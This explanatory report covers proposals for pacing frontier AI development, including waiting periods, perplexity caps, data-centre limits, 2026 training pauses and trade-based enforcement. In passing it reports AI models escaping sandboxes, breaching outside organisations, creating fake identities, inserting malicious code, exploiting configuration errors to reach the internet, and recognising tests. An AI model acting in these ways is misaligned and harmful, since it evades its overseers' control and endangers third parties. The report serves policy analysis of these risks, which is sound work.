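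Other developers had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Meta had also seen models escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running them. It adds that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

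The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries about a more capable swarm that is no better aligned. In September he thought that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He published no calculation to support that forecast.

Developers' public positions changed quickly. In June, Anthropic said that a meaningful slowdown would need agreement among several well-funded developers in several countries (Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*). In July, employees of several frontier developers signed a letter asking for government support for an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. Amodei signed it and Anthropic endorsed it (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Sloan's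 *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

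The first is to embed evaluators in every frontier developer, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do. If a developer promised to slow down, the evaluators could see whether it had. Amodei compares them to bank examiners. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank examiners have an effect only because they are backed by serious government penalties, while an evaluator such as METR can't stop a training run at Anthropic.

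In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast AI may advance unchecked. They would need government support, partly because a joint slowdown could break antitrust law.

The third step is to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the Cold War negotiations that capped American and Soviet missiles.

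That comparison has a weakness. As the same article explains, satellites can count missiles, but a data centre that is training a new model looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. Amodei concedes that developers might find ways round limits on what goes into training.

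### How a speed limit would work

His November essay proposes writing the speed limit into domestic law. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a model before using it freely to build the next one.

Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build each generation, and its newest model makes researchers 1.5 times as productive as the previous model did. If the researchers have to wait 90 days before using the new model, they do 60 days' worth of work in that time with the previous one. The remaining work takes another 120 days, so the generation takes 210 days instead of 180. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is testing on itself would add less than five days.

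Now suppose the newest model makes researchers ten times as productive as the older one does, and could help them build its successor in 14 days. If they have to wait 90 days to use it, they can spend that time doing work with the older model that would take nine days with the new one. They then need five more days with the new model, so the successor takes 95 days instead of 14. A waiting period therefore barely slows ordinary progress, but it greatly slows self-improvement that would otherwise be too fast to supervise.

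A developer could evade the rule by updating a model continuously and never declaring a new one. Evaluators with access to internal records could check which version the researchers and their agents had used, but the law would still need to define how large a change makes a model new.

Amodei's last principle ties safety standards to levels of capability. This depends on measuring capability well, but models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

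According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed a simpler measure for pacing AI development. In November, it published figures showing how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so an agreement could limit how far perplexity may fall in a year.

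Developers would have to measure perplexity on the same text, and in the same units because models divide text into pieces differently. Someone other than the developers would also need to keep the text secret, or a developer could train on it. Perplexity also misses much of what models learn later through reinforcement learning, including how to act as agents, so a developer could keep to the limit and put its effort into that stage instead.

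Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of data centres each may add. It argues that self-improvement depends so heavily on new capacity that even this coarse limit would cause a significant delay. Large data centres are hard to hide, so this limit is the easiest of the four to check from abroad.

| What the rule would limit | Who would decide | How cheating might show | Main gap |
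|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a new model to build its successor | Regulators, under a new law | Records of which model did the work | Gradual updates that a developer doesn't call a new model |
| Models whose safeguards don't match their capability | Regulators, with licensed testers | Repeat tests and reports from staff | Models that recognise tests |
| Yearly improvement in perplexity | Not settled | An outsider measures it on secret text | Gains from later training |
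| New data-centre capacity | The US and Chinese governments | Satellite images and electricity use | Better use of existing chips |

### What happened when developers paused

The pauses of 2026 took place without any agreement between rivals.

| Developer | What stopped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Varied by project | OpenAI let projects resume one at a time, and many were still waiting on 18 August |
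| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | It resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones tested the safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Both resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, announced in November | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Now planned for January |

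Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the training pause in August as OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns. OpenAI had evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the critical level for hacking, and it had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pause development at that level. This is a rare case of a company carrying out at least part of an expensive safety commitment.

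Before ending its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced this only on 23 October, so a rival that had promised to stay paused for as long as OpenAI did could have waited three weeks too long.

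Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

There is no public sign that any competitor gained from OpenAI's pauses or held back to match them. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new models. A two-week pause is short compared with the few months that often separate the leading American companies, according to Mathur, and a paused developer can still run small experiments and prepare data. Anthropic's delay is a harder test, but its effect on the companies' ranking won't be visible for months.

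The pauses are evidence against the simplest account of the race, in which no developer will stop first. But none of them required a developer to give up its position in the race. 80,000 Hours notes that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

### Does a careful leader speed up the race?

A company that pauses occasionally can still speed up the race. Rivals learn what is possible from each stronger model, as they did from OpenAI's o1, and investors gain a reason to fund those rivals. Anthropic is particularly open to this criticism because it warns about the race while being one of the leaders. Karpf points out that Amodei's concern in September didn't lead him to delay Anthropic's share listing.

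Amodei concedes this but replies that many organisations can build powerful AI and that the danger depends heavily on how they do it, so a careful company can make the total risk lower than it would be without that company. In a footnote, he adds that a company behind the leaders can also drive the race to the top, though less powerfully.

Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, answers that Anthropic encourages rivals to copy its safety practices but also to race to superintelligence. That might be a fair exchange if the practices were good enough, but he considers them woefully inadequate. And if a company can set an example from second place, it doesn't need to push the frontier to do so. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, or would notice and stop if it couldn't.

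The footnote weakens Anthropic's case. The extra influence a company gains by being first instead of a close second must by itself justify the acceleration, and nobody has measured that influence. Anthropic's history suggests it may be small. OpenAI followed Anthropic's safety framework with one of its own within three months in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was still the stronger model. A company that fell far behind would have more trouble recruiting and could no longer study the most dangerous systems firsthand, which gives a careful company good reason to stay close to the front but much less reason to lead.

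### Washington, Beijing and the Paris call

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's September essay within two days, according to The New Indian Express. President Trump rejected it, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and saying that whoever wins AI wins. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said nothing else would matter if China led.

The Chinese reaction was hostile too. The state-run *Global Times*, as quoted in Alberto's newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, called the essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The suspicion has some basis. Amodei wants the United States to slow down while also limiting China's access to chips, stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models and tightening security. Beijing could see this as a plan to keep China behind.

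The New Indian Express relates the dispute to a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Depending on the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and how sure the countries are that the prize exists, they may both race, both pause, or both want to pause but fear that the other won't. In a fourth outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up, which Amodei's export controls are meant to prevent. But in the model, the laggard stops racing when it sees a catastrophe as more harmful, not when it has fewer chips. Showing Beijing the evidence from incidents might therefore change its plans more than chip controls would, although the controls could still lengthen the lead.

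Chinese leaders may not need much persuading to avoid a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* judges that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warns that American efforts to get there first could provoke it to do so. In September the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents and to hold further talks, which Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding during an emergency, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

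Smaller countries went further, at least in writing. Canada, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain backed November's Paris call, along with ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. According to BetaKit, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The call remains open to new signatures, but without the United States, China, Google and Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have no assurance from it that their main competitors will do the same.

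### How long a lead can last

Amodei puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones. Several leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw if they turn out to be dangerous. American developers who hold back a capability should therefore expect something similar to be freely available within about a year, unless Chinese developers also hold back. They can use that time to fix the software flaws that a model with that capability would exploit.

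A lead can also give developers time for safety research. Suppose the leaders are nine months ahead and slow to half their normal pace, while the followers keep theirs. The gap closes by half a month every month, so the lead lasts 18 months. In that time the leaders make only nine months' worth of progress, which gives them nine extra months for safety work. If they stopped completely, the lead would last nine months and they would again gain nine. Slowing down more sharply gives them the time sooner, but the total always equals the lead.

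That changes if the followers' pace depends on the leaders'. Followers who learn by copying may slow down when there is less to copy. But they may instead speed up, for example if they steal the leaders' methods or respond to the slowdown by investing more.

| Followers' pace while the leaders run at half speed | How long the nine-month lead lasts | Extra time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of normal | 36 months | 18 months |
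| Normal | 18 months | 9 months |
| 125% of normal | 12 months | 6 months |

These figures assume that the leaders use up their whole lead. If they wanted to stay three months ahead, they would have two-thirds as much time.

A company that slows down alone can do so only for as long as its lead over the next company lasts, and among the top American developers that lead is often just a few months. If a rule slowed all of them together, they could slow down for as long as their joint lead over China lasts. This is the strongest argument for Amodei's second step, and it doesn't depend on China's consent.

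Some writers think the American lead is safer than the figures suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's, and growing. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, claims that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could therefore set the pace of progress by itself. But much of China's progress has come from learning what American developers had already discovered, and a large advantage in chips doesn't prevent that.

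Whether the lead is long enough depends on how long alignment will take. Six to 12 months is at most the low end of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, so the United States would probably need a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the offer was serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could manage. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might develop the technology first and because he believes developers can build AI safely.

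### Making market access depend on safety tests

Countries without a leading developer could still decide which AI models companies may sell to them. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) presents a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for a group that would admit only models that have passed agreed tests and independent audits. The group might include India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the European Union, and its members would also share testing facilities and incident reports. LaForge and Orr suggest preparing a common position before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

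The threat of being shut out of these markets could be large enough to make developers take care. In the earlier worked example, where buyers pay nothing extra for care, shutting hasty developers out of 1.3% of the market would make care worthwhile for a developer whose rival is careful. If the rival is hasty, the figure rises to about 20%. The countries that LaForge and Orr name produce more than a quarter of the world's economic output, though their share of AI revenue may be smaller. These countries would also have to identify hasty developers reliably.

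The proposal takes effect only when a model is sold, so like any limit on releases it misses what developers do with unreleased models. To cover that work, the countries would have to demand audits inside the company. A developer could also refuse to comply and sell them an older model. Businesses in those countries would then fall behind American competitors, and their governments might soon feel pressure to give way.

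### What the Montreal Protocol did with trade

The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying chemicals then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Negotiators worried that production would simply move to countries that hadn't joined, so they banned members from importing CFCs from non-members from 1990, and from exporting to most of them from 1993. Members also had to stop importing certain products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the same limits.

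So a country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers, and lost more of them as others joined. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and it also helped that richer members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every other country eventually did too. The trade limits and the fund arrived at about the same time, so nobody can say precisely how much each achieved.

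DuPont's history with CFCs shows how this kind of pressure can change a leading company's position. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and in 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. It then cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when strict regulation looked unlikely. By 1986 American producers faced the prospect of domestic rules that wouldn't bind their foreign competitors, which gave DuPont a further reason to back international limits.

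Even then, DuPont was slow to keep its promise. In early March 1988, its chief executive told three senators that the evidence didn't justify drastic cuts. Later that month, a panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer had thinned over much of the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. In the 13 years since DuPont advertised its pledge, it had never been clear what evidence would trigger it. The pledge alone had not led DuPont to phase out CFCs, but the evidence, the treaty and the prospect of selling substitutes together did.

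AI developers have less reason to follow DuPont's example. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, whereas frontier models are almost the whole business of Anthropic and OpenAI. DuPont could also sell the same customers a substitute. A model released later, after more testing, might serve as one for AI developers, but only if rivals couldn't release theirs sooner. And no government thought CFCs would decide the balance of power, as some think AI might.

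The treaty's members could also detect cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. Anyone with the right instruments can sample the atmosphere for CFCs, but a secret training run leaves no comparable trace.

The treaty's founders included the United States and the main European producers, so they controlled most of the supply of CFCs as well as the demand. LaForge and Orr's middle powers are mostly customers, and customs officers can't stop people from downloading an open-weight model. Some of them do have a producer's power over chips, which are physical goods made in few factories. The only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines is Dutch, and South Korea makes most of the specialised memory that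 AI chips use. If those governments supplied only data centres whose owners accepted safety inspections, they could influence training as well as sales. They would risk retaliation from the United States, their main military ally.
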